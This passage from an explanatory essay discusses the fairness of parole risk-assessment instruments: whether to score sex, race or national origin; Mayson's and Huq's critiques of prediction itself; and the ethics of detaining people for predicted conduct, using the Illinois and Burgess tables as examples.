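Sex is a harder comparison because it, too, is usually permanent. Corbett-Davies and Goel favour scoring it. Women are typically less likely to commit a violent crime than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk and can lead judges to treat them too harshly, even though the rule against unequal treatment is meant to protect them. Some places, including Wisconsin, have therefore adopted separate instruments for women. Starr disagrees because separate scoring also raises men's ratings, so a man who would never have reoffended is penalized for other men's conduct.

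The same argument for accuracy could support scoring race if the recorded difference were large, but the case for scoring race is much weaker. Slobogin, who generally defends risk instruments, writes that race alone is not a particularly strong predictor. Studies of early and modern tools likewise suggest that adding race improves prediction little. The racial difference in records also depends more heavily on where police look and whom parole agents send back, at least for minor offences and broken parole rules.

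A further reason comes from Hellman, who argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that a distinction between people is wrong when it demeans some of them, and that history and social position determine whether it does. When Illinois officially counted race against Black youths, it repeated a long-standing public claim that Black people were criminal by nature. Counting a person's young age against them has no such history.

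By that standard, national origin in the Burgess table is a mixed case, because it probably favoured the sons of Italians over the sons of Irishmen, although Italians then had much lower standing. A critic who objects only to demeaning distinctions may find little wrong with this. Underwood's objection applies fully, because the Irishman's son lost the point for something he could not change.

### Whether prediction itself is at fault

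Some critics consider the choice of inputs secondary. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), Mayson argues that racial inequality in risk assessment comes from "the nature of prediction itself". Any forecast projects the past forward, so if officials arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate forecast of arrest will be higher for Black people. She argues that leaving out race or adjusting the scores only distorts the forecast, and that returning to judges' intuition makes the inequality harder to see.

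She proposes asking first whether the data fairly represent serious crime. If they do not, the state has no basis for predicting it and must not substitute an event that is easier to count, such as any arrest. If they do, the state should respond to high risk with support wherever it can. The Illinois tables fail her first test, because the outcome they predicted included broken parole rules as well as new crimes.

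Huq would judge an instrument by the net burden it places on a racial minority over time, including the harm that imprisonment does to families and neighbourhoods. A minority can also benefit if the instrument prevents crimes against its members, so the calculation could favour some uses of prediction. Nobody can calculate the net burden for Illinois, because the effect of the scores on time in prison is unknown.

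A more radical objection is to detaining people for predicted conduct at all. If the board in the example holds everyone with a high rating, it holds 800 people, including 320 who would have complied with parole. Those 320 lose their freedom for something they were never going to do. They would still lose it if both groups had the same base rate, the instrument used neither race nor a proxy for it, and the records were perfect.

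Without predictions, a board could release all 2,000 people and accept 600 violations instead of 120, or hold all 2,000 and detain 1,400 who would have kept parole. Anyone who thinks the state may never detain a person for future conduct has to accept one of these results, or a fixed rule between them that ignores risk, while anyone who accepts the forecast has to justify holding the 320.

The second position is easier to defend for parole than for detention before trial, because a parole applicant has already been convicted and the board can hold him only within the term the law allows. How much this helps depends on the length of the term. Slobogin would set a fairly narrow range based on what the offender deserves, release him at the bottom of it unless an instrument rates him a high risk for violent crime, and let an expert parole board decide the rest. Under his proposal, a forecast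 could keep a man with a range of three to four years in prison for at most one extra year, whereas an Illinois prisoner with a term of one to ten years could be held for nine extra years.
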